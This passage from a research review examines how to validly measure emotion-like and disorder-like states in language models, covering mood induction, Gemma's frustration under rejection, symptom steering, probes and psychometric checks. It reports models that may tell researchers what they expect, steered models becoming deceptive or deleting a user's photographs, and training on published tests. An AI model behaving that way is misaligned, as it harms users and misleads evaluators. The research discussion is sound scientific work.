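As a control, some runs replaced the mindfulness exercise with neutral material. This lowered the ratings much less, so the drop wasn't only due to the extra text between the sad story and the question. Héctor Aceituno Cea, an outside expert who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, points out that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise. But Wekenborg told Nautilus that the negative bias in the completions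 went away. If both are right, either the ratings and the completions don't closely follow a single underlying state, or the completions are a less sensitive measure.

Aceituno Cea also notes that the researchers ran each condition only five times and measured the completion bias in only one model. Even if a model shows an effect in all five runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate of the effect extends down to about 48%. More runs would narrow this interval, but they wouldn't show what happens when the wording changes. Alba María Mármol Romero, the other expert, considers the effect of wording the larger problem, since small changes in phrasing or in the order of the options can produce completely different answers.

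Wekenborg and her colleagues say that the models have no real emotions and that their responses come from patterns in the training data. They leave open how far the results apply to people. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Could AI transform mental health research?*, reports that Wekenborg's team prompted the models "to mimic" the seven states, and "mimic" seems the right word for what the ratings show.

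Wekenborg compares the models to laboratory animals. Researchers can disable a gene in a mouse, see behaviour that looks a little like borderline personality disorder, and learn from it without saying that the mouse has the disorder. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a language model, unlike a mouse, may have been trained on papers about the disorder, and its output can reflect those papers and any cues about what the researchers hope to see.

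### When the subject can guess the answer

Demand characteristics, which the psychiatrist Martin Orne described in 1962, are cues that let participants work out what an experiment is testing and give the response they think the experimenter wants. The problem may be less serious in people than psychologists long assumed. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the size of the effects. It also cites an account in which demand characteristics affect responses only if participants are aware of the hypothesis, want to comply, and know how.

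All three seem likely in a language model. Its training data probably describes mood induction, post-training rewards it for giving users what they seem to want, and raising a number on a scale is easy. The reassuring result from people may therefore not apply to models. Wekenborg accepts that the models may have recognised the design and given the answers the researchers seemed to expect, but she replies that the output changed, "and that's the important thing". That is a good answer if the concern is that a stressed doctor will get worse advice from a hospital chatbot. It is less satisfactory if the aim is to learn how sadness produces negative thinking, because a model that gives the expected answers may show the bias for a different reason.

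Researchers who study people use cover stories, avoid hinting at the correct response, and ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. Asking is easier with a model, because an experimenter can copy the conversation at any point, ask the copy what the study is testing, and continue the original undisturbed.

A stronger control would vary the stated expectation separately from the mood. In separate runs, researchers would give the model either a sad story or a neutral one. With each story, they would tell it half the time that they expect more negative completions and half the time that they expect more positive ones. If the sad story raises the share of negative completions from 30% to 60% under both stated expectations, demand explains little. If the completions follow the stated expectation instead, the story was mostly a cue to what the researchers expected. Adding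 an angry review of a vacuum cleaner, with as many negative words as the sad story, would help test whether negative text simply makes more negative text likely.

Another way to reduce demand effects is to train the model beforehand instead of putting a sad story in the conversation. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained some Llama and Qwen models on examples of maladaptive choices and others on healthy ones. It then compared how the models completed open-ended sentences from a psychological test and how likely they were to pick the depressive answers on a depression inventory. The models trained on maladaptive choices gave more depressive responses on both.

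Here nothing in the prompt suggests that the model should be sad, and the tendency lasts beyond one conversation. But the Persona Selection Model predicts the same result. Training on a depressed person's choices makes it more likely that the Assistant is a depressed character, who will also complete sentences gloomily.

### Distress that nobody asked for

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied something closer to a spontaneous problem. They gave nine models from seven families tasks such as a number puzzle with no solution, and had the user reject every answer. In most conditions the rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Nobody mentioned emotions or asked the model how it felt. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration. A second model rescored 260 of the replies, and its scores were within one point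 of Claude's 78% of the time.

After eight turns, more than 70% of the conversations with Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or higher. The model's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the last. In one of its milder replies it wrote "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and in the worst ones it wrote in capitals and became incoherent. Gemini models also became harshly self-critical, but for every other model fewer than 1% of the conversations scored 5 or higher.

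Demand characteristics are a poor explanation for this. All the models received the same prompts, and a request to try again hardly suggests that a breakdown is expected. Soligo and colleagues also told Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible would count as a win. If Gemma were only producing the responses the prompt called for, it would presumably have stayed calm. In three-turn conversations, these instructions cut the average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the replies still scored 5 or more.

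The difference between the model families seems to arise in post-training. Soligo and colleagues had base and post-trained models continue the same partly written replies. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved broadly similarly. When the partial reply was neutral, post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

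Gemma may only be imitating a distressed person, but that matters much less in practice if it plays the same fragile character for every user, without instructions and despite reassurance. The study doesn't establish impairment, because its scores measure emotional language and even a calm model would fail an impossible puzzle. To test for impairment, researchers could follow the seven rejections with an easy, solvable problem and check whether Gemma does worse on it than after seven friendly messages.

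### Symptoms that sustain one another

Lee and colleagues make the much stronger claim that language models contain the computational structure of a mental disorder. They rely on the network theory of psychopathology, which Denny Borsboom, a psychologist and co-author of the study, proposed for people. In this theory, a disorder is a state in which symptoms keep one another going. For example, criticism may make someone feel guilty. The guilt lowers their mood, the low mood makes them feel hopeless, and the hopelessness makes the guilt worse, so they can stay depressed long after the criticism has stopped.

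A loop of this kind doesn't always last. In a simplified version, each symptom passes on a fixed multiple of its own strength:

guilt after one round = a × b × c × guilt before

Suppose criticism raises Ann's guilt to 10, and each link passes on 90% of what it receives. Her low mood then reaches 9, her hopelessness 8.1, and her guilt returns at 7.3. After three rounds her guilt is down to 3.9, and she recovers without help. If each link passes on 110%, her guilt returns at 13.3 and keeps growing until it reaches some ceiling. If a therapist then weakens one link to 70%, each round multiplies her guilt by 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.85, and all three symptoms fade. Besides predicting that symptoms occur together, the theory predicts that they outlast their trigger if the links are strong enough, and that weakening a single link can end all of them.

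Lee and colleagues looked for such loops in twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. The twelve symptoms they studied form six opposed pairs, such as guilt and lack of remorse, or low self-esteem and grandiosity. Some of the training sentences for the symptom features analyse or deny a symptom, and these were labelled as not expressing it. This sensible precaution makes it harder for the guilt feature to respond only to the word "guilt".

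The main experiment had 50 steps. At each step the model answered the same 30 questions about itself, such as "Do you tend to want to harm yourself?" When it answered a question, it could see its answers from the previous step to the other 29, but not to that one. For the first 25 steps, the researchers steered the model towards one symptom on the four questions most closely related to that symptom, then switched the steering off.

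Steering one symptom activated the others, and many of them persisted to the end. Symptoms mostly activated others in the same group, depressive or manic. An algorithm that infers causes from sequences of measurements found dense loops within each group and few links between them. All these effects tended to be stronger in larger models.

### Is the loop in the model or in the transcript?

These results are less surprising than they sound, because anything that persists from one step to the next is in the written answers that the researchers feed back to the model. The model keeps no activations between steps.

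A program that knew nothing about depression could produce the same spread and persistence. Suppose it gives each answer a level of gloom equal to the average of the 29 answers it can see:

new gloom of an answer = (total gloom − its old gloom) / 29

If the researchers hold four answers at the maximum of 1 and start the other 26 at 0, those 26 reach about 0.98 after 25 steps. When the steering stops, the total stays constant, because summing the formula over all 30 answers gives (30 × total − total) / 29 = total. A single scale from gloomy to elated would also produce the two groups, since the researchers chose the symptoms as opposites.

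A real model doesn't have to average in this way and could drift back to its usual tone, so it is a meaningful finding that it often didn't. But the setup is also a clear case of demand, because the instructions told the model that it was "capable of subjective experience" and should describe its experience and beliefs, which discourages the reply most post-trained models would otherwise give.

The causal analysis doesn't remove the difficulty. Each answer depends on earlier answers to other questions, so the task itself makes loops possible. The algorithm also assumes that the measurements include every common cause within the system, an assumption that Lee and colleagues call strong and often difficult to justify. One missing cause could be the model's inference about what kind of character is speaking. Gloomy answers about guilt would make a depressed character more likely, and the model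 would then answer the questions about hope and self-esteem as that character. Guilt would lead to hopelessness only through the character, whereas in the network theory symptoms act on one another directly.

Lee and colleagues fitted their causal model to the 25 steps with steering. They could use it to predict each symptom in the 25 steps without steering, and test whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions from a single scale of gloom.

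They also tested how the symptom features affect behaviour. A steered model either advised another model about a personal problem or played a game in which each player could invest coconuts, do nothing or raid the other. Steering towards negative bias made the model less helpful and cooperative, and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant. This is good evidence that the features affect decisions well beyond the questions about symptoms, but the model was steered throughout, so the results provide little evidence about loops.

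In one experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models a set of previous answers and then told them to respond normally, in one version threatening punishment for abnormal responses. Some sets expressed many related symptoms, while others expressed a single symptom with about the same overall strength. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, the instruction worked less well after the sets with many symptoms. Lee and colleagues argue that models merely trying to stay coherent would instead hold on more firmly to a single repeated symptom, as most of the smaller models did.

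This counts against simple repetition, but not against the idea that the model infers a character. Someone who feels guilty when accused, pessimistic about plans and afraid of risks is a recognisable depressed person, while someone who answers every question with guilt sounds like a broken machine. The researchers also made the sets differently. They steered all 30 answers in the single-symptom sets, but took the other sets from late in the main experiment, when they were steering four answers or none.

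A more serious problem with calling this a state in which a model is trapped is that three large models wrote all the sets of answers that the twelve models read. Most of the models had therefore never been in the condition whose correction they were "resisting". They were continuing a transcript in which another model sounded depressed.

Lee and colleagues reply that "persona" is too loose a term to yield falsifiable predictions, but acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every alternative. They also deny that their results show subjective distress. Their study shows that symptom features exist, influence decisions and tend to occur together in groups familiar to clinicians. The claim that models run the computations of a mental disorder seems premature, because the evidence also fits a model that has only learned how depressed people talk.

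### Intervening on the cause

Clinicians sometimes test a formulation by changing what they think maintains the problem. If avoidance keeps a patient's phobia going, the fear should fade once the patient stops avoiding. The network theory allows the same kind of test in a model. Researchers could suppress only hopelessness after the steering stops and see whether guilt and low mood fade too. As a control, they would need to suppress a symptom outside the causal graph's loop. If guilt and low mood fade equally in both cases, their persistence depends little on the particular links in the loop.

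Soligo and colleagues built 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one frustrated and one calm, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on other kinds of questions and in longer conversations, with no loss in mathematics or reasoning. The training also reportedly reduced signs of negative emotion in both the text and the activations. This is impressive as a treatment, but it doesn't show what caused the frustration. Training a model to be calm would probably reduce frustrated replies whatever had produced them, much as aspirin relieves headaches with different causes. Soligo and colleagues warn that in more capable models, removing the expression of emotion might leave the underlying problem in place.

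Gemma's frustration would also be a better test case for a self-sustaining loop than a questionnaire repeated 50 times. Each apology stays in the conversation and may make Gemma's next reply more abject. A researcher could test this by keeping the user's seven rejections but replacing Gemma's earlier replies with calm ones that contain the same wrong answers. If the score on the eighth turn drops from 5.5 to near 1.5, Gemma's own words were sustaining the frustration, but if it stays high, the rejections were enough to produce it.

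Keido Labs plans to suppress emotion detection in a model called Alexithymic Gemma, both to validate its intervention methods and to show how the deficit affects behaviour. In May 2026, the lab still listed the model as "coming soon".

The term "alexithymia" could mislead, because it refers to difficulty with a person's own feelings, while Keeman's experiments concern emotion in stories about other people. Overlooking a user's grief would be a different problem, so researchers would have to test separately whether the model also describes its own states less well. They would also need to compare it with a version of Gemma given equally large but random changes, to check that any loss of empathy doesn't come from general damage.

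Alexithymic Gemma could still help to separate an impairment from an imitation of one. Researchers could compare it with an ordinary Gemma instructed to ignore people's feelings. Both might respond to the father with the empty college fund by explaining how to reconcile a bank statement, and get the same low score for empathy. The researchers could then withdraw the instructions and ask each model to work out what has upset him. The ordinary Gemma should manage this easily. If the suppression removed an ability, the altered one should still fail, even though it can read the statement and add up the six withdrawals.

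## What would a valid clinical measurement require?

Suppose Alexithymic Gemma can't work out what has upset the father with the empty college fund. Before calling this a deficit in emotion detection, a researcher would need to know whether the model would score similarly in other conversations and if the question were reworded. The researcher would also need to check whether the test measures something else, such as reading comprehension, and decide how low a score must be to count as a deficit. Clinical psychologists have standard methods for answering these questions about people. Some work even better for models, but others rely on assumptions about the subject that aren't true of a model.

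### Who is measured?

A depression score belongs to the person who filled in the questionnaire. With a language model, it could belong to the weights, which serve many users at once, to a persona such as the Assistant, or to a single conversation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare these candidates as possible locations of a mind, if there is one. Even if the model has no mind, a psychologist has to choose among them, because the choice determines what counts as measuring the same subject twice.

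The weights are an awkward subject for clinical measurement because they produce such different behavior in different contexts. A single conversation is more unified than it may seem. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries information forward from earlier tokens. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment supports their reply because it changed a model's choice by altering only the stored computation while leaving the text unchanged.

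The right subject depends on the construct. Anxiety about bad news is a state, so the natural subject is the conversation. A trait should show up across many conversations, and if the Persona Selection Model is right, it belongs to the persona. *GenPT* (2026) defines the examinee this way, as a model under a specified persona. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that the same model may show different traits when the topic or system instructions change, so a claim like "Gemma is neurotic" needs to specify the prompt. Alexithymic Gemma is a simpler case because its makers plan to alter the model itself, so the deficit should appear in every persona it plays.

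### Many outputs are not many subjects

A researcher who runs six models 100 times each has 600 outputs, but outputs from the same model tend to be alike. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much this matters in surveys, and *GYROval* (2026) applies his formula to language models:

effective observations = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of outputs, m is the number per model, and ρ measures how much more alike two outputs are if they come from the same model (0 means no more alike, and 1 means identical). If ρ is 0.3, the 600 outputs are equivalent to 600 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 20 independent observations. Running each model 1,000 times would still give about 20, because the result cannot exceed the number of models divided by ρ, which is 6 / 0.3 = 20. A researcher who treats the outputs as 600 subjects will report a margin of error about 5.5 times too small.

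Even 20 may be too high a count. Keeman's six models are the base and post-trained versions of only three, and two of those three are Llamas. The usual statistical corrections also work poorly with so few models. According to *GYROval*, they need about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

This arithmetic applies to claims about models in general. A claim about one model can be tested on that model alone, but it needs many different texts, because 100 answers to one story reveal little about how the model would respond to another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every output separately would have inflated the effective sample more than a hundredfold.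 *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from that model's possible answers, though not independent participants.

### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) separates three checks for models: repeating the same prompt, rewording it, and changing the settings or the model version. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero addresses only part of the first check. Small numerical differences and unannounced updates can still change the answer, and the model may still be sensitive to wording.

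*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compared results on a classic personality scale with results on reworded variants. People's results hardly changed, while those of four language models generally changed much more.

Measurements based on activations have the same problem as those based on answers. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and built a probe from each of the 36 possible pairs, keeping the tasks in the prompts the same. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to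 +0.94, depending only on the pair of prompts.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Comparisons between models using a single pair of prompts had a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54. The four models may not differ much, which would leave little for the probe to detect, but adding three models from two other families didn't help. Emotion vectors are also differences between averages, so it would be worth building the "desperate" vector from several sets of story instructions and checking that the results agree.

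Low reliability also limits how strongly two measures can correlate. If their errors are unrelated, then:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A probe with a reliability of 0.6 and a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7 can be expected to correlate at no more than √0.42 ≈ 0.65, even if both measure exactly the same thing. The highest correlation Anthropic found between emotion vectors and the emotion in Claude's replies was 0.46. That would be about 71% of the maximum with these reliabilities, but about half of the maximum if both measures had a reliability of 0.9, which would raise the maximum to 0.9.

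The ceiling can also show that noise alone doesn't explain a weak correlation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about behaviours such as adding disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. Noise in the ratings capped the correlations between self-reports and ratings at 0.55 to 0.78, but the actual correlations averaged 0.09. Only verbosity came reasonably close to its ceiling, with a correlation of 0.40, and that estimate was uncertain.

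### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Psychologists often check reliability by asking whether the items of a questionnaire agree with one another. This can mislead badly when the subject is a model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. About half the items run in each direction. A worrier should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who tends to choose high numbers will agree with both. Averaging each kind of item separates the trait from the habit:

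trait = midpoint + (average on "worry" items − average on "calm" items) / 2

bias = (average on "worry" items + average on "calm" items) / 2 − midpoint

On a balanced questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to every item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. A questionnaire with only "worry" items would make the same model look anxious.

Among people, the two averages for neuroticism had a correlation of −0.82, as expected if people differ mainly in how much they worry. Among models, the correlation was +0.68. Meyer and colleagues use the formula (1 + r) / 2 to convert a correlation r into the share of the differences that comes from bias, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. The figures for the other four traits were similar. Commercial models had less bias than open ones, but more than the average person.

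The shares may be high partly because developers have trained their models to have similar personalities, leaving little besides bias to vary. Even so, the questionnaire would be a poor way to tell the models apart. Its items would also appear to agree with each other. On scales whose items are almost all scored in the same direction, the models' consistency scores reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good, but on balanced scales consistency fell to about zero. This matters for clinical work because the items on symptom checklists are usually scored in the same direction. For example, every item on the GAD-7, a common anxiety scale, describes a symptom.

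Some clinical questionnaires include validity scales, which flag patients who understate or exaggerate their symptoms. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapted this idea to models' reports about their own knowledge. Its six indices fell into the two groups that clinicians would expect, under-reporting and over-reporting, which together explained 94.6% of the variation. This result is promising, but the indices could also be consistent because they share a bias. To validate them, a researcher could instruct a model to exaggerate or conceal something and check that the corresponding index rises.

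### Convergent and discriminant validity

No one can check an anxiety score against anxiety itself. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that psychologists should instead test the predictions of the theory in which a construct such as anxiety appears. If a score measures anxiety, it should rise before an exam, fall after reassurance and predict avoidance. When a prediction fails, either the score doesn't measure anxiety or the theory is wrong.

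Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in 1959. Researchers measure at least two constructs by at least two methods, then correlate every measure with every other. In this invented example, a researcher measures anxiety and sadness in many conversations, using both probes and self-reports. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Anxiety, probe | Sadness, probe | Anxiety, self-report | Sadness, self-report |
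|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Sadness, probe | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Anxiety, self-report | **0.55** | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Sadness, self-report | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.40 | (0.82) |

The numbers in bold are correlations between two methods of measuring the same construct. Convergent validity requires them to be substantial, and discriminant validity requires them to be higher than the correlations between different constructs. The strictest of Campbell and Fiske's rules, as restated in an ergonomics paper, *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), requires them to be higher even than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. The bold numbers here meet that rule, since 0.50 is higher than both 0.45 and 0.40.

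Suppose the anxiety probe also correlated at 0.55 with self-reported sadness. It would then apparently be measuring how negative the conversation was. A researcher who had measured only anxiety would miss this, because the bold numbers would be unchanged.

Something like this happened in *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), which compared probes with self-reports in eight models. Each model had 100 conversations and rated how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. Across the 32 combinations of model and construct, the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own construct in only 9, when picking one of the four probes at random would give about 8. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest much more closely than the probe for happiness. A more sensitive test did find somewhat stronger associations with the matching probes,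 so the ratings have some specificity.

Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking the question typically shifted the probe's score by about three standard deviations, and that a question about the length of the reply shifted it by about as much. The model's ratings were only weakly related to the score during its previous reply, and more strongly related to the score just after the question. Measuring the activations just before the answer, as Anthropic did with Claude, may therefore make self-reports look more accurate than they are. A researcher who wants to know how a conversation affected a model should read the probe before asking the question.

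When two methods give conflicting results, a third can help. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a "pain" direction to several models' activations while they worked on neutral tasks, and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B didn't report pain in any of 2,880 trials with steering, but a probe distinguished pain from sadness almost perfectly. When given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and switching on a lamp, the model deleted the photographs at least 80% of the time when steered towards "pain" and at most 29% of the time when steered towards "sadness". The probe and the behaviour both indicate a difference that doesn't appear in the self-reports.

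They don't show that the difference is pain. When Ferrara had models complete sentences about how they felt, the direction led them to produce words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. If the direction represents something closer to self-blame, a model that doesn't report pain is partly right, though a report that "nothing changed" is still wrong. Ferrara's main comparison included sadness and fear but not guilt or shame, the constructs most likely to be confused with pain.

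### Do human questionnaires keep their meaning?

Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance, which means that the items measure the same thing in both. In the usual statistical model, each answer has three parts:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading is how strongly it depends on the trait. Suppose a worry questionnaire includes "I sleep badly". A model may always choose the lowest answer because it doesn't sleep, so for the model the item has a loading of zero and a different baseline than it has for people. The model's total score will then be lower than that of an equally worried person, if the comparison makes sense at all.

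Lin describes increasingly strict levels of invariance. The same items have to group together in people and models, then their loadings have to match, and then their baselines. Researchers can compare average scores only at the last level, and models often fail at the first. Lin reports that when researchers looked for the expected traits in models' answers to personality questionnaires, the items tended to group by whether agreement raised or lowered the score rather than by their content. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also gives a personality test as an example of failed invariance, and concludes that either the test is flawed or personality, if models have one, works differently in them.

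One response is to write questionnaires specifically for models, as Contreras did. He found five groups of items, such as guardedness and verbosity, which mostly reappeared when he left out any one developer's models. None of the five had a reliable correlation with the human "Big Five" traits. The structure was better, but the self-reports were still inaccurate, as the average correlation of 0.09 shows. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters found it slightly more guarded. A questionnaire can therefore be consistent and suited to models but still be a poor measure of what they do.

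### Would an untrained network pass?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for language models, in which the researcher replaces the weights with random numbers and repeats the whole analysis to see whether it still finds something.

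In one experiment, researchers trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did far better than chance at every layer, but there was no layer where they did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network can support a good probe because it still converts each word into its own list of numbers, so its activations keep some information about words like "awful". The result shows that comparing a probe with chance is too weak a test. It doesn't show that larger models fail to represent sentiment, because BERT is small by current standards and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers.

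The test is cheap for a small model. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + B)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Keeman's perfect scores would be easier to interpret next to the score of a randomised Llama on the same vignettes.

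Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with up to 7 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. Another model then described each feature, and the descriptions often scored about equally well for both. But features in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature for "hopelessness" is therefore more convincing if it responds to many different wordings.

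Other baselines can rule out other explanations for a probe's accuracy. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified one of ten emotions 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 54.6%, so vocabulary alone could account for most of the probe's accuracy. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a second model as the baseline. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail it, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had never produced those responses, reached 0.72 on the same prompts, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the prompts rather than from anything specific to the larger model.

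### Norms and cut-offs

Clinicians usually read a score of 15 or more out of 21 on the GAD-7 as severe anxiety. Cut-offs like this come from comparing people's scores with diagnoses that clinicians made separately, often in an interview. Models have no such diagnoses, so Gemini 3.0 Pro's anxiety score of 15 in the couch study has no clinical meaning, even if it is reliable.

It isn't clear what population could supply norms either. Meyer and colleagues tried to include nearly every suitable open model with 1 to 70 billion parameters on a major sharing site, but the average depends on which companies release many sizes of the same model. The average also goes out of date. Suppose models released this year average 50 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 60 is one standard deviation above average. If next year's models average 58 with a standard deviation of 4,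 the same model with the same score is only half a standard deviation above average. Human norms shift over decades, but a commercial model can change under the same name between two sessions, which is why Lin advises researchers to record the exact version and date.

The unaltered copy that Schulz and Scheuber suggest as a baseline is a better standard for measuring change, since it needs no population. It can show that a model's score rose after a distressing conversation, but not whether the original level was a problem. To judge the level itself, researchers could base a cut-off on consequences. For example, 40 could be the cut-off on some measure if models that score above it abandon solvable tasks twice as often as those that score below it. Researchers would need to check the cut-off again for each new model.

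### Practical obstacles

Probes, steering and random-weight baselines all require access to the weights. For most commercial models, only the developer can use these methods, and the developer has an interest in the result. Outsiders can test open models thoroughly, but they can't assume the results apply to Claude or ChatGPT.

The work also needs people who can write a clinical vignette and interpret a patching experiment, and few researchers have trained in both. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers often use different words for the same idea or give the same word different meanings, so Laubrock includes an appendix that translates between the two fields. Collaboration helps, but each side has to understand the other's controls well enough to notice when one is missing.

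The hardest obstacle may be that developers can train on whatever researchers measure. Ferrara's models rarely named the injected pain, but after brief training on 80 tasks, the smaller ones did so on every new task. That training used the correct answers, which Ferrara knew because the pain had been injected. Nobody knows the correct answers for anxiety, so a scale that developers train on may measure only the training. Publishing test materials makes this more likely. Keeman released his 480 texts openly, which was the right decision for replication, but future models may learn from them. Researchers could publish half of a stimulus set and keep the rest private, then compare a model's results on the two halves.

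### A protocol for cognitive distortion

Keeman lists cognitive distortions among the constructs he wants to cover in future sets of texts. These are habitual errors of reasoning that cognitive therapists look for, such as overgeneralisation, in which someone takes one setback as evidence about everything else. For example, someone might burn dinner and conclude that they will fail their driving test. This is a good construct to start with because researchers can check a model's conclusions against what it can do.

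**Stimuli and controls.** The researchers write 60 scenarios in which an assistant attempts a task, such as repairing a spreadsheet formula. The model then predicts how many of ten further tasks it will get right. Each scenario has four versions, and the texts avoid words such as "hopeless" and "always", which would suggest the distorted answer. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

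| What happened | Next ten tasks | Actual success | Prediction by an accurate model | Prediction by a model that overgeneralises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeded | Unrelated | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The model failed | Unrelated | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Another assistant failed | Unrelated | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The model failed | Similar | 30% | 30% | 30% |

To find the actual success rate, the researchers copy the conversation and have the copy attempt the tasks. This matters because a failure might make the model perform worse, in which case some pessimism is justified. The score is:

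overgeneralisation = (predicted after success − predicted after failure) − (actual after success − actual after failure)

For the model in the last column, this is (80 − 50) − (80 − 75) = 25 points. The version with another assistant tests whether any bad news lowers the prediction, and the version with similar tasks tests whether the model can still lower its prediction when it should.

The subject is one post-trained model in its default persona, and every run starts a new conversation. Eight wordings of the question guard against the problem Noël found. Half ask how many tasks the model will get wrong, so that a preference for high or low numbers cancels out.

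**Human ratings.** Before running any model on the texts, the researchers ask readers who don't know the hypothesis to rate how interesting and how negative each version is, and how well the failure predicts performance on the next ten tasks. The researchers drop any scenario in which readers think the failure does predict performance on those unrelated tasks.

**Preregistered prediction.** The researchers publish their prediction, analysis and exclusion rules in advance. They might predict an overgeneralisation score of at least 10 points, and a much smaller drop after another assistant's failure. They average all the runs and wordings for each scenario, so the sample size is 60 scenarios, however many outputs they collect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across scenarios, the margin of error is 1.96 × 25 / √60 ≈ 6 points, which is small enough to test the prediction.

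**Intervention.** Other authors write pairs of stories in which a character has a setback and draws either a sweeping conclusion or a reasonable one. The difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of story gives a candidate direction for overgeneralisation. The researchers check that this direction separates new stories better than word counts or a randomised network, then subtract it while the model reads about its failure and makes its prediction. If the direction represents overgeneralisation, the prediction for unrelated tasks should rise from 50% towards 75%, while the prediction for similar tasks should stay near 30%. A direction that simply makes the model optimistic would raise both predictions. For comparison, the researchers also subtract a sadness direction and several random directions, using Ferrara's method of scaling them to disrupt the model's output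 equally.

**Blind scoring.** The main score needs no judge, but the model also explains each prediction. Three cognitive therapists rate the explanations for overgeneralisation without knowing which model wrote them or whether it was steered. A language model shouldn't be the only judge, because on one of Contreras's scales, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

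Three results would count against the claim that the researchers' direction represents overgeneralisation. If the model's predictions after a failure match its actual success rate, it doesn't overgeneralise in these scenarios, even if its explanations sound gloomy. If its predictions fall just as far after another assistant's failure, the researchers have measured a response to bad news in general. The most informative negative result would be a large overgeneralisation score together with an intervention that raises predictions for unrelated and similar tasks equally, say from 50% to 75% and from 30% to 55% respectively. The model's judgement about unrelated tasks would then look corrected, but it would have become overconfident about similar tasks, which it usually fails, and the researchers would have to give up their claim.
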